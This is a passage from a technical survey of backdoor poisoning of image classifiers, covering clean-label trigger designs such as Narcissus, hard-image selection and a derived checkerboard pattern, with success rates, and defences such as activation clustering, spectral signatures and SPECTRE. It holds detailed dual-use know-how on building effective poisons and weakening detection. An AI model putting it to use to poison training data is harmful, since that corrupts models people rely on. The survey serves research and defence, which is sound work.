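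The attack did not need a surrogate that closely matched the victim. Across nine pairings of three architectures, it succeeded 82% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the best surrogate was the most accurate network rather than the one most like the victim. Sleeper Agent with one surrogate had succeeded about 30% of the time on unfamiliar architectures, using twenty times as many poisoned images. Even a surrogate trained only on public images, with no further training on birds, produced a trigger that succeeded 86% of the time. Too much training on birds made the trigger worse, probably because it left the surrogate's loss on them so low that the search could reduce it little further.

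Optimising the trigger made it conspicuous in another way, by giving it a lot of fine, rapidly varying detail. A detector that looks for such detail flagged every triggered image. When Zeng and colleagues restricted the search to smoother patterns, the detector flagged 59%. But the smoother trigger needed 400 poisoned images to succeed 90% of the time, while the original had a higher success rate with 25.

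### Poisoning the hardest images

Zeng and colleagues chose at random which birds would carry the trigger. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) deliberately selected which images to poison, without changing the trigger. Their attacker also supplies images for only one class, for example as the sole contributor of photographs of a plant that grows in one region.

False labels help a backdoor because nothing in the image except the trigger explains them. Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that some correctly labelled images have a similar effect. A bird in an unusual pose or against an unusual background, for example, may be hard to recognise from the features that other birds share. If such images carry the trigger, the network is more likely to learn it. Turner and colleagues had altered ordinary images to make them hard to classify, whereas Nguyen and colleagues looked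 for images that were already hard.

To find them without seeing the other classes, they used a network that someone else had trained on a large public dataset. It turns each image xᵢ into a feature vector zᵢ. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and an image's hardness is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the target class:

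s(x) = (d(x, x₁) + … + d(x, xₖ))/k.

If k is 2 and the cosines with the two nearest neighbours are 0.8 and 0.6, the distances are 0.2 and 0.4 and the score is 0.3. A typical image, with cosines of 0.97 and 0.95, scores 0.04. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores. On one CIFAR-10 class, the score correlated at 0.50 with a standard measure of difficulty that requires training a network on all ten classes.

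The table shows the effect on the success rates (in per cent) of three fixed triggers in CIFAR-10, with 10% of the target class poisoned (500 images) and a ResNet-18 as the victim. The hardness scores came from a network trained on ImageNet with labels.

| Trigger | Random images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard-patterned patch | 45.01 | 92.14 |
| Hello Kitty overlay | 37.55 | 60.86 |
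| Sine wave (SIG) | 60.54 | 85.42 |

Selection helped much less on traffic signs, which don't look much like the photographs in ImageNet. There the patch improved only from 5.8% to 8.5%, and the sine wave from 48% to 56%.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied their method to Narcissus, with 25 poisons in CIFAR-10. Averaged over three runs, the attack succeeded 13.06% of the time with the easiest images, 56.16% with random ones and 89.65% with the hardest. The trigger and the number of poisons were the same throughout, so the choice of images alone could determine whether the attack worked. The result for random images is far below the 97.36% that Zeng and colleagues reported for the same number of poisons. The two teams may have used different target classes and training settings, but neither paper explains the difference.

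### Whether optimising the trigger is still worthwhile

*SAGE* directly compares an optimised trigger with fixed triggers on hard images. Each attack poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 10% of the target class, and the victim was always a ResNet-18 trained with the same settings. The results below are averages over ten runs, before any defence.

| Trigger | Choice of images | Success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
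|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | random | 91.2 | 95.2 |
| Fixed patch | hard | 89.7 | 94.7 |
| Blended overlay | hard | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| Sine wave | hard | 93.7 | 94.5 |

With this many poisons, optimising the trigger had no clear advantage over choosing the images well. Only four percentage points separate the four attacks, so their order means little. Nguyen and colleagues' own figure for the blended overlay, with the same share of the class poisoned, was at most 61%, so a change of training settings or implementation can make a much larger difference.

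The comparison also uses 500 poisons, a number at which Narcissus has the least advantage. Zeng and colleagues designed it for attackers who can place only a few images, and they used 25. With 25 correctly labelled poisons chosen at random, they found that a fixed patch succeeded 2.6% of the time and an overlay 1.4%. Optimisation also produces a fainter trigger, though sometimes only slightly. The Narcissus trigger changes no pixel in the poisons by more than 16, compared with 20 for the usual sine wave and 51 for an overlay at opacity 0.2.

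Selecting images takes little computation. The attacker runs the target-class images once through a downloaded network and compares the resulting vectors, without training anything. They also need a supply of images to choose from. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with 5% of the class poisoned, restricting the choice to a fifth of the class lowered the sine wave's success rate from 76% to 69%, still well above the 45% for random images. Someone who has bought an expired web domain can choose only from the images the dataset lists there.

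### Choosing the images to suit the trigger

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*. They measured an image's hardness by forgetting events, the times in training when a network misclassifies an image it had previously got right. They refined this measure by considering which wrong class the network predicted and giving more weight to unusual mistakes.

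In the simplest version, each wrong class has a weight of one minus its share of all mistakes on the target class. Suppose networks mistake airplanes for birds in 60% of cases, for ships in 30% and for trucks in 10%, which gives weights of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. An airplane mistaken for a bird ten times scores 10 × 0.4 = 4. One mistaken for a bird four times, a ship three times and a truck three times scores 1.6 + 2.1 + 2.7 = 6.4, so the attacker prefers the second image, although both were misclassified ten times. Weighting the mistakes helped most with triggers that cover a large part of the image.

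Wu and colleagues also favoured images that hide the trigger, such as pictures with a dark corner for a black patch or a busy background for an overlay. They made the trigger stronger in blue, which human eyes are less sensitive to. The table shows the success rates in per cent with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

| Changes to the attack | Patch | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.47 | 53.41 |
| Hard images | 70.03 | 70.65 |
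| Images that hide the trigger | 21.33 | 57.89 |
| Altered colours | 38.67 | 60.46 |
| Hard images and altered colours | 86.15 | 84.13 |
| All three | 77.67 | 77.51 |

With the other two changes in place, hiding the trigger therefore lowered the attack's success rate by about seven to eight percentage points, because the images that hide it best are not always the hardest ones. Wu and colleagues judged concealment by image-similarity formulas and example pictures, so the gain in stealth is less certain than the loss in success.

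Wu and colleagues also tested Narcissus, which succeeded 99% of the time with 25 random images, close to the original result and far above that of Nguyen and colleagues. With only two random images, 0.004% of CIFAR-10, it succeeded 46.11% of the time, and choosing the two by their score raised this to 96.12%. As with Lederer and colleagues' trigger, it is unclear how much of this success is due to the poisons, because Wu and colleagues do not give the same trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned network alongside these figures. Counting forgetting events also requires training a network on the whole dataset, whereas the main attraction of Narcissus was that it did not need it.

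On larger datasets, selection did not always make up for a weak trigger. Wu and colleagues poisoned half of a Tiny-ImageNet class, or 250 images, and their best selection methods raised the patch's success rate from 17% to 39% and the overlay's from 28% to 44%. Zeng and colleagues had reached 86% on that dataset with 50 Narcissus poisons. On CIFAR-100, however, a patch on 100 well-chosen images succeeded 80% of the time, whereas Tajalli and colleagues measured 33% for Narcissus with 150 poisons. The set-ups differed, but these figures make it unlikely that either method is better on every dataset.

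Selecting hard images made dirty-label attacks less successful. When Wu and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of CIFAR-100 and changed the labels, a patch attack succeeded 69% of the time with random images, 28% with images chosen by their own score, and 7% with images chosen by forgetting events. They suggest that a cat labelled "airplane" is already harder to classify than the oddest real airplane, so a method that picks odd airplanes leaves out the most useful images. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' explanation that hard images work because they resemble mislabelled ones.

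### Changing only the labels

An attacker who works as an annotator may be able to change labels but not images. The trigger then has to be something that some images already contain, such as a certain tint. Researchers call this a clean-image backdoor. It is a dirty-label attack, although its name resembles "clean-label".

Such attacks usually lower clean accuracy. If the attacker relabels bluish pictures as "airplane", the model may also misclassify ordinary bluish test pictures. Relabelling fewer images reduces this damage but weakens the backdoor. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier methods often lost more than eight percentage points of clean accuracy, averaged over six datasets, to reach a 50% success rate.

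They looked for a natural variation that a network could learn from very few examples. Their method trains three networks together. A generator G takes an image x, its label y and a switch c, which is 0 or 1, and produces an altered image x̂. A discriminator D tries to distinguish altered images from real ones, which forces the generator to keep its changes natural. A recogniser Q tries to work out the position of the switch from the altered image, which forces the generator to make the two settings look different. The full objective is

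E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂, y))] − λE[log Q(c | x̂, y)],

where E is an average and λ sets the importance of the last term. D is trained to raise this value, and G and Q to lower it. All three networks receive the label, which encourages the generator to vary something other than what distinguishes the classes. On most datasets it learned to vary colour, and on handwritten digits the thickness of the strokes.

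The recogniser then scores the real training images outside the target class, and the attacker relabels those that most resemble what the generator produces when the switch is at 1. At test time, the attacker uses the generator to add the same variation to a new image. As with Narcissus, the trigger is stronger at test time than in the poisons.

Xu and colleagues proved that the success rate is at least 1 − δ − ε. Here δ is the share of images like the relabelled ones that the model fails to assign to the target class, and ε measures how much the generator's images differ statistically from those images. If δ is 0.03 and ε is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time. The bound does not guarantee that δ or ε will be small, or that the model will stay accurate on clean images.

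In the experiments, relabelling 0.1% of the images outside the target class lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2% on average. In CIFAR-10, that is about 45 images, and the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time. On CIFAR-100, relabelling 0.1% gave a success rate of 45.9%, and relabelling 0.5% raised it to 92.1%. The method therefore mostly avoids the trade-off between success and clean accuracy, but not on every dataset at the lowest rate.

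Optimisation made the attack much more successful. When Xu and colleagues removed the recogniser and relabelled the darkest images instead, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.5% to 2.87% at a poison rate of 0.1%, and from 100% to 42.9% at 1%. The computation took at most two hours on one high-end graphics processor for each dataset. An attacker who could see only a tenth of CIFAR-10 still succeeded 90.3% of the time.

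The attacker must pass each test image through the generator and give it the image's true class, so a simple sticker or pair of glasses would not work as the trigger. The poisoned images are unaltered but wrongly labelled, and a person who compared an image with its label would notice, though finding 45 such errors among 50,000 images is harder. CleanLab, a tool that uses a model's predictions to find labelling mistakes, failed to separate the poisons from correctly labelled images in Xu and colleagues' test.

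## Checkerboard, a trigger derived without optimisation

Fixed patterns such as patches and sine waves take almost no work to make, but if the poisoned images keep their correct labels, the attacker usually has to poison many of them or choose them carefully. *Checkerboard* (May 2026) challenges Abbasi and colleagues' view that effective clean-label attacks typically need elaborate optimisation, inside knowledge or surrogate data. The paper derives a trigger algebraically from a general assumption about photographs, without training a surrogate model or looking at any images. The trigger makes pixels alternately lighter and darker in a chessboard pattern. The attacker adds it to randomly chosen images of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

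### A shift that stands out from natural variation

Every picture of a bird has its own pose and background, but all the poisoned pictures share the trigger. The researchers reasoned that a network should learn a trigger easily if the change it makes to an image is large compared with the usual differences between photographs. Brightening a whole picture by 10 out of 255 hardly stands out, because photographs differ in brightness by far more than that. A change of the same size stands out much more if it alters the picture in a way that photographs almost never vary.

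The Fisher ratio puts a number on this. Take any measurement that is a weighted sum of an image's pixel values, and compare its average on clean images with its average on the same images after adding the trigger. The ratio is

(difference between the averages)² / (variance on clean images + variance on triggered images).

Suppose the trigger raises the measurement by 10. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 50 in both groups, the ratio is 100/5,000, or 0.02. If the standard deviation is only 5, the ratio is 100/50, or 2, which is a hundred times as large.

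The trigger is αδ, where α is its strength and δ is a pattern with values between −1 and 1. The researchers judged each pattern by the measurement that gives it the highest ratio. Adding a fixed pattern moves the average image by αδ but does not change how much images vary, so the highest ratio works out as

(α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel value varies across images and how closely each pair of pixels varies together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives the most weight to the directions in which images vary least. Suppose images have just two pixels, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9, so that both are usually light or both dark. The pattern (1, 1) brightens both pixels, and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is about 1.05. The pattern (1, −1) changes each pixel by the same amount but brightens one and darkens the other, and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is 20.

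Two theoretical studies reached similar conclusions about which trigger works best, though their proofs cover only attacks that change the labels. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, proved that the best fixed trigger of a given size points in the direction in which clean data thin out fastest. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, even a tiny trigger in that direction can work. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved that for a simple linear classifier the most damaging trigger lies along the direction of least variance, where the clean images do little to counteract it. They found the same tendency in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the images poisoned.

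### Why the pattern alternates

An attacker with no images cannot calculate Σ, so the derivation replaces it with two assumptions. One is that the trigger should change red, green and blue equally, so that it affects only how light each pixel is. The other is that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, where a pixel's neighbours are the ones directly above, below, left and right of it. If gᵢ is the pattern's value at pixel i, the attacker now has to choose values between −1 and 1 that maximise

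λ × (the sum of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² over all neighbouring pairs) + β × (the sum of gᵢ² over all pixels),

where λ and β are positive constants. The first sum is large when neighbours differ sharply, which is unusual in photographs. The second sum is the same for every pattern made up only of 1s and −1s.

A two-by-two pixel grid has four pairs of neighbouring pixels, and each pair with opposite values adds (1 − (−1))² = 4 to the first sum.

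| Pattern | Top row | Bottom row | Pairs that differ | First sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripe | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 2 | 8 |
| Checkerboard | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 4 | 16 |

No pair can add more than 4, and on a grid of any size the checkerboard reaches that maximum for every pair, so it has the highest score whatever the values of λ and β. The only pattern that equals it is the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped. In real images, pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so the exact best pattern depends on the images, but the researchers showed that the checkerboard still scores highest under a further simplifying assumption.

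The result is more sensitive to the definition of a neighbour. The same small grid has two diagonal pairs, whose values match in the checkerboard and differ in the stripe. If diagonal pairs counted as much as the others, both patterns would score 16. On a large grid, stripes score higher than the checkerboard once a diagonal pair counts for more than about half as much as a horizontal or vertical one. The algebra also cannot show that a network will learn the highest-scoring pattern fastest, because it only compares clean images with triggered ones and does not model training.

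### Results with few poisons

The researchers tested the trigger on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CelebA-8 and IN-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. CelebA-8 groups celebrity photographs into eight classes by whether the person is smiling, has their mouth slightly open and wears heavy makeup. The victim model was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

They compared the checkerboard with nine other clean-label attacks, using the same number of poisons for each. Eight of the nine also had the same perturbation budget. The exception, BAAT, uses a generative model to edit what the picture shows, so a limit on pixel changes does not suit it. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the trigger at the same strength in training and testing. COMBAT, the best of the eight on IN-100, alternates between training a trigger generator and a surrogate model.

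| Dataset | Poisons | Share of target class | Budget | Checkerboard | Best rival with the same budget | BAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 10/255 | 95.72 | 10.18 (Yu and colleagues) | 34.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 10/255 | 96.39 | 11.42 (Narcissus) | 83.30 |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 10/255 | 100 | 47.82 (Yu and colleagues) | 37.01 |
| IN-100 | 520 | 40% | 16/255 | 83.76 | 57.68 (COMBAT) | 93.40 |

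Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned network's. The attack's success depended on the poisons, since unpoisoned networks assigned at most 5.2% of images with the checkerboard to the target class.

On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image gave a success rate of 74.41%. The choice of target class made little difference, and the success rate averaged 93.04% across all ten classes. IN-100, with its larger and more detailed photographs, was much harder to poison. Reducing the number of poisoned images there from 520 to 460 cut the success rate from 83.76% to 59.23%.

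Making the checkerboard poisons took less than 0.1 seconds on every dataset. Six of the optimised attacks generally took between about 17 minutes and 28 hours on the same graphics processor, including the time to train any surrogate. Barni and colleagues' sine wave was as quick to apply as the checkerboard, but succeeded only 0.36% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisons. Changing only the fixed pattern, from the sine wave to the checkerboard, raised the success rate by 95 percentage points.

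The attack was less reliable on transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them, than on convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. With 20 poisons in CIFAR-10, it succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on four convolutional networks, but only 50% and 36% of the time on two transformers. With 100 poisons, the transformer rates rose to 76% and 54%. The transformers were also less accurate on clean images, and the researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 is too small for them to learn either the task or the trigger well. A test with pretrained networks supports this explanation. After further training on the poisoned IN-100, the transformer Swin-T misclassified 79% of triggered images, close to the 82% and 85% for two convolutional networks.

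Training with a stronger trigger does not always improve the attack. Flynn and colleagues proved that in one version of their linear model, the classifier's reliance on the trigger is roughly aα/(b + cα²), where α is the training strength and a, b and c are positive constants. If all three constants are 1, reliance is 0.5 at a strength of 1 but only 0.3 at a strength of 3. A very strong trigger makes the poisons so easy to separate that the classifier can fit them while relying on it only a little. The checkerboard results partly support this. On CIFAR-10, training at 4/255 and testing at 10/255 gave a success rate of 95.92%, no worse than training at 10/255. On IN-100, however, lowering the training strength from 16/255 to 12/255 reduced the success rate from 98% to 89%, with the test strength fixed at 24/255.

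### Eight patterns under the same conditions

To check whether the derivation had picked a good pattern, the researchers compared eight patterns on CIFAR-10, each with 20 poisons and a strength of 10/255. They found two of the patterns by estimating Σ from all 50,000 clean training images and searching numerically for the highest δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. One search could change red, green and blue separately, and the other had to change them equally.

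| Pattern | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Random colour noise | 0.64 |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.15 |
| Calculated from the data, colours free to differ | 10.23 |
| Coarser checkerboard | 33.93 |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.44 |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01 |
| Calculated from the data, lightness only | 93.48 |
| Checkerboard | 95.72 |

The pattern calculated from the data under the lightness restriction looked like a slightly irregular checkerboard and worked almost as well as a true checkerboard. This supports the assumption about neighbouring pixels, because an attacker who measured the images would arrive at nearly the same trigger.

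The other calculated pattern is a problem for the theory. A search that can treat the colours separately covers more patterns, so it should find a Fisher ratio at least as high, but its pattern succeeded only 10.23% of the time. A trigger can therefore stand out from natural variation and still be hard to learn. Much of the checkerboard's success depends on the restriction to lightness, which the researchers justified separately, by arguing that differences in lightness are a more dependable cue across networks. This may help explain why Truong and colleagues had only modest success with an overlay built from the directions in which images vary least, even though they changed the labels.

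The simplified score also does not correctly rank the patterns below the winner. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,984 neighbouring pairs of pixels, and all of them differ in the checkerboard. In comparison, 992 differ in either kind of stripe, 960 in the coarser checkerboard, and about half in random light and dark pixels. These four patterns have nearly the same score, but their success rates range from 4% to 84%. The two kinds of stripe have identical scores, yet their success rates differ by 26 percentage points. The score does not measure regular repetition, which may make a pattern easier for a network to detect. The comparison used only one dataset and one target class, so a different pattern might perform best with others.

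### How the rivals do with more poisons

Most of the rival attacks scored close to zero on CIFAR-10, partly because the test used fewer poisons and weaker triggers than the attacks were designed for. Turner and colleagues' attack, for example, normally uses a fully visible patch at test time, but here the patch could change no pixel by more than 10.

Narcissus succeeded 0.53% of the time with 20 poisons, compared with about 91% with 500 in the tests reported in *SAGE*. The number of poisons does not explain the whole gap, since Zeng and colleagues reached 97.36% with 25. Their trigger was stronger than the 10/255 allowed here, especially at test time. However, making the test trigger 50% stronger raised the success rate of Narcissus only to 0.97%, and Zeng and colleagues still measured about 31% when they cut the training strength to 2/255, so strength probably doesn't explain the whole gap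 either. The two teams also chose different target classes, and results for Narcissus vary widely between other studies.

An appendix to *Checkerboard* gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, which it describes as obtained with each rival's published settings. The table compares these rates with the main results and with Yu and colleagues' measurements of several attacks at their own settings, also with 500 poisons. A dash means Yu and colleagues did not test the attack. All figures are percentages.

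| Attack | 20 poisons at 10/255 | 500 poisons, appendix | 500 poisons, own settings (Yu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 0.57 | 23.12 | 96 |
| Sine wave | 0.36 | 92.5 | – |
| Invisible Poison | 0.60 | 73.1 | 98 |
| Narcissus | 0.53 | 50.1 | 92 |
| Yu and colleagues | 10.18 | 93.1 | 93 |
| Hybrid | 7.04 | 90.53 | – |
| COMBAT | 6.08 | 92.18 | – |
| Sleeper Agent | 0.70 | 61.3 | 71 |
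| BAAT | 34.99 | 95.12 | – |
| Checkerboard | 95.72 | 100 | – |

With 500 poisons, five of the nine rivals exceeded 90%, including the sine wave, which takes no more computation than the checkerboard. The appendix probably understates several of the others. Its figures for Turner and colleagues, Invisible Poison, Narcissus and Sleeper Agent match, after rounding, those Yu and colleagues obtained when they limited every trigger to 16/255 in both training and testing. Yu and colleagues also tested the first three at each attack's own settings, and all three exceeded 90%. Some of those settings allow a much more visible trigger at test time, so the higher figures do not mean that the attacks are equally well hidden.

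A later paper by several of the same researchers also casts doubt on the figure of 23.12% for Turner and colleagues' attack. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a detector only on attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues' attack, the sine wave and BAAT all passed 80% with 500 poisons, and COMBAT did so with 2,500. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, only BAAT of these four did. The checkerboard's success on CIFAR-100 with just 50 poisons is therefore notable even compared with attacks that were not limited to 50.

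The checkerboard's clearest advantage is that it works with few poisoned images and a faint trigger. The comparison omitted some strong optimised attacks, so it does not show that the checkerboard beats them all at this. Feng and colleagues' ShadowPrint, for instance, worked on CIFAR-10 with only five poisoned images, though it used a stronger pattern and needed a surrogate. The researchers also did not select hard images to poison for the rival attacks, which had greatly improved Narcissus in Wu and colleagues' tests.

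"Few poisons" also describes CIFAR-10 and CelebA-8 better than IN-100, where the 520 poisons are 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class's 1,300 images. To place that many, an attacker would have to supply a large part of one class. They could lose only a few of the poisons before the attack weakened, because its success drops with 460.

### Blurring and compression

A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next is easy to blur away, because blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings and the light and dark pixels cancel out. Strong blurring cut the checkerboard's success rate from 95.72% to less than 1% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.76% to between 10% and 13% on IN-100. It also lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and two to three on IN-100. Light blurring had almost no effect on the attack.

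JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, worked even better. At all but the lightest level tested, it reduced the attack's success to below 1% on both datasets. On IN-100, the mildest compression that achieved this lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. This could seriously hinder anyone planting the pattern in web images, since websites often resize and recompress what users upload. Shrinking a photograph averages neighbouring pixels, so it would probably weaken the pattern too. The researchers avoided this problem by adding the trigger at the resolution the network used.

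These treatments make the attack harder but do not stop it. A coarser checkerboard regained part of the lost success after blurring or compression, and more of it when the trigger was stronger at test time. The researchers also used more poisons in these tests, so the gain did not come only from the change of pattern. With the original number of poisons and no blurring, the coarser pattern had been much less effective than the fine one.

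The researchers also tried a defence designed for this trigger. It estimates how much of the checkerboard an image contains and subtracts that amount before the image reaches the network. This cut the attack's success rate to 50% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on IN-100 with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but using a stronger trigger at test time restored most of the lost success.

They found that most of the general-purpose detectors they tried missed the poisons, but they did not report searching the training set with the same estimate. The estimate is the sum of the pixel values on the light squares minus the sum on the dark squares, divided by the number of values. In a typical photograph the two sums nearly cancel, whereas the trigger shifts the result by up to 10 out of 255. By the logic of the Fisher ratio, a defender who knows which pattern to look for should easily find a trigger that stands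 out so far from natural variation.

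## Detectors that look for a separate group within a class

A defender who does not know the trigger may still be able to find its effect on a trained model. The defender trains a network on the whole suspect dataset and records the features it computes for every training image. Suppose the attacker has added a trigger to pictures of trucks and labelled them "deer". The network classifies both these pictures and real deer as deer, but it uses the trigger to classify the trucks and legs and antlers to classify the real deer. The images labelled "deer" may therefore form two groups in feature space. The defender deletes the group that seems to be poisoned and trains a new network on the remaining images.

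The search has to use features because pixels vary too much between images for the trigger to stand out. Training amplifies the trigger's effect on the features.

### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple version of this search. The method takes the last hidden layer's output for every image with a given label and compresses each output to a vector of ten numbers. It then places two centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

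The clustering always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning. The defender can quickly compare the sizes of the groups. In most of the poisoned classes that Chen, Carvalho and colleagues examined, 15% of the images were poisons and the split was 15 to 85. Clean classes split more evenly, and the most uneven split was 30 to 70. The defender can also calculate a silhouette score, which is higher when images lie much closer to their own group than to the other. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlapped slightly.

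The most reliable check was to train a new network without one of the groups and use it to classify the excluded images. In one test, the excluded group was mostly nines with a trigger, labelled "0". The new network classified 90% of them as nines and only 1% as zeros. When the excluded group was genuine zeros, the new network classified 96% of them as zeros. This check takes more computation because it requires retraining.

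The image experiments used patches and changed labels, as in BadNets. With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the method put 99.97% of images in the correct group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On traffic signs with a trigger resembling a Post-it note, and 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, it made no mistakes. It also worked on a class that combined sevens, eights and nines and contained poisons made from fours, fives and sixes. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest that this is because the network was trained to separate sevens, eights and nines from fours, fives and sixes, but not from each other. These poison rates are high, however. On the traffic signs, the researchers could not plant a backdoor with 10% or less of the class poisoned.

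### Scoring images along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each image a score instead of dividing the class into groups. For an image with feature vector h, the score is

((h − μ) · v)²,

where μ is the average feature vector for the image's label and v is the direction, of length one, in which images with that label vary most. The defender removes the images with the highest scores, taking one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisons they expect.

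The method relies on the poisons being numerous enough, and far enough from the clean images, to determine the direction v. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the average poison differs from the average clean image by the vector Δ, the covariance matrix of the whole class is

(1 − ε)Σ₁ + εΣ₂ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the clean images and the poisons. The last term adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line joining the two averages. The score finds the poisons only if this makes the line, or something close to it, the direction of greatest variance.

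Suppose there are two features, with variances of 4 and 1 in both groups, and the groups' averages differ only on the second, where the clean images average 0 and the poisons average 10. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the variance of the second feature across the class is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 10. This exceeds the first feature's variance of 4, so v points along the second feature. The class average on that feature is 1, so an image at the centre of the poisons scores (10 − 1)² = 81, and one at the centre of the clean images scores (0 − 1)² = 1. The table shows what happens with fewer or closer poisons.

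| Share of class poisoned | Distance between averages | Variance of first feature | Variance of second feature | Score at the centre of the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 10 | 81 |
| 2% | 10 | 4 | 2.96 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 3.25 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the first feature varies most, so the method scores images on a feature unrelated to the backdoor. This happens in the second row even though the poisons are as far from the clean images as they are in the first row.

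Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates nearly all the poisons from nearly all the clean images if ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance in any direction within either group. Halving the number of poisons therefore doubles the squared distance needed for the guarantee. The condition can require a larger distance than necessary. In the example, it requires about 15 at a poison rate of 10%, although 10 was enough.

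They tested the method on CIFAR-10, using a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger and changing the labels of the poisoned images. With 500 poisons (10% of the target class's clean images), it missed at most seven in the eight main runs. With 250 poisons, it missed none in four runs, but 57 in the worst. The backdoor was also least effective in that run, succeeding 74% of the time. A network that has learned the trigger only weakly seems to separate the poisons less clearly from clean images. After the suspected poisons were removed, a newly trained network misclassified triggered images about as rarely as one trained on clean data.

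The defender also loses clean images. If they expect up to 250 poisons and don't know which class contains them, the published procedure removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean.

### Correcting for natural variation

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that the direction Spectral Signatures uses to score images often fails to separate poisoned images from clean ones. They added a single-pixel trigger to CIFAR-10 trucks and labelled them "deer". With 500 poisons, Spectral Signatures cut the attack's success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate only fell from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, the defence raised it from 62.7% to 83.4%, because it deleted clean images and left the poisons in place. The result for 250 poisons was much worse than Tran and colleagues had reported for the same number, so the classes and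 the trigger matter as well as the number of poisons.

SPECTRE corrects for natural variation before it looks for poisons. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean images with a robust method, which a small share of planted data can shift only slightly. It then rescales the features so that, according to this estimate, clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the second row of the table above, whitening halves the first feature, reducing its variance from 4 to 1. The second feature's variance stays at about 3, so it stands out even though only 2% of the images are poisons.

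Robust estimation needs many more images than features, but a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images and the network produced 4,096 features. SPECTRE therefore starts by reducing the features to k directions, where k is at most about 100. It may discard the direction that separates the poisoned images if k is too small, and the estimate becomes unreliable if k is too large. No single value of k worked for every attack, so the method tries many values and keeps the one with the highest average outlier score.

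That score combines several directions and gives the most weight to those with the most variance left after whitening. A direction with variance λ has a weight proportional to

exp(4(λ − 1)/(λₘₐₓ − 1)),

where λₘₐₓ is the largest variance in any direction. In the example, the weights are e⁰ = 1 for the first feature and e⁴ ≈ 55 for the second, so the second feature gets about 98% of the total weight. Scoring along only the top direction, as Spectral Signatures does, left 118 of 500 poisons in one test, while the combined score left none.

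With the single-pixel trigger, SPECTRE cut the attack's success rate to 0.1% or less at all three poison rates. Hayase and colleagues also tested SPECTRE on Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. The table shows how many poisons each method removed when the attacker used small pixel changes to make the images hard to classify. Each method was allowed to remove one and a half times as many images as there were poisons. For the clustering method, the researchers chose the better of the two groups and removed images from it at random.

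| Poisons in the class | Spectral Signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 245 | 250 |
| 125 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| 62 | 0 | 5 | 62 |

Spectral Signatures went from finding every poison to finding none when the number of poisons halved, much as the two-feature example would suggest. In a test with 250 faint sine-wave poisons, this time with changed labels, SPECTRE removed 248 using its robust covariance estimate. It removed 105 with an ordinary covariance estimate, which the poisons distort, and 2 without whitening.

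SPECTRE still requires the defender to estimate the number of poisoned images. The defender does not need to know the target class, because SPECTRE can select the class with the highest average score. This was the target class in every test where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time.

### Using variation shared across classes

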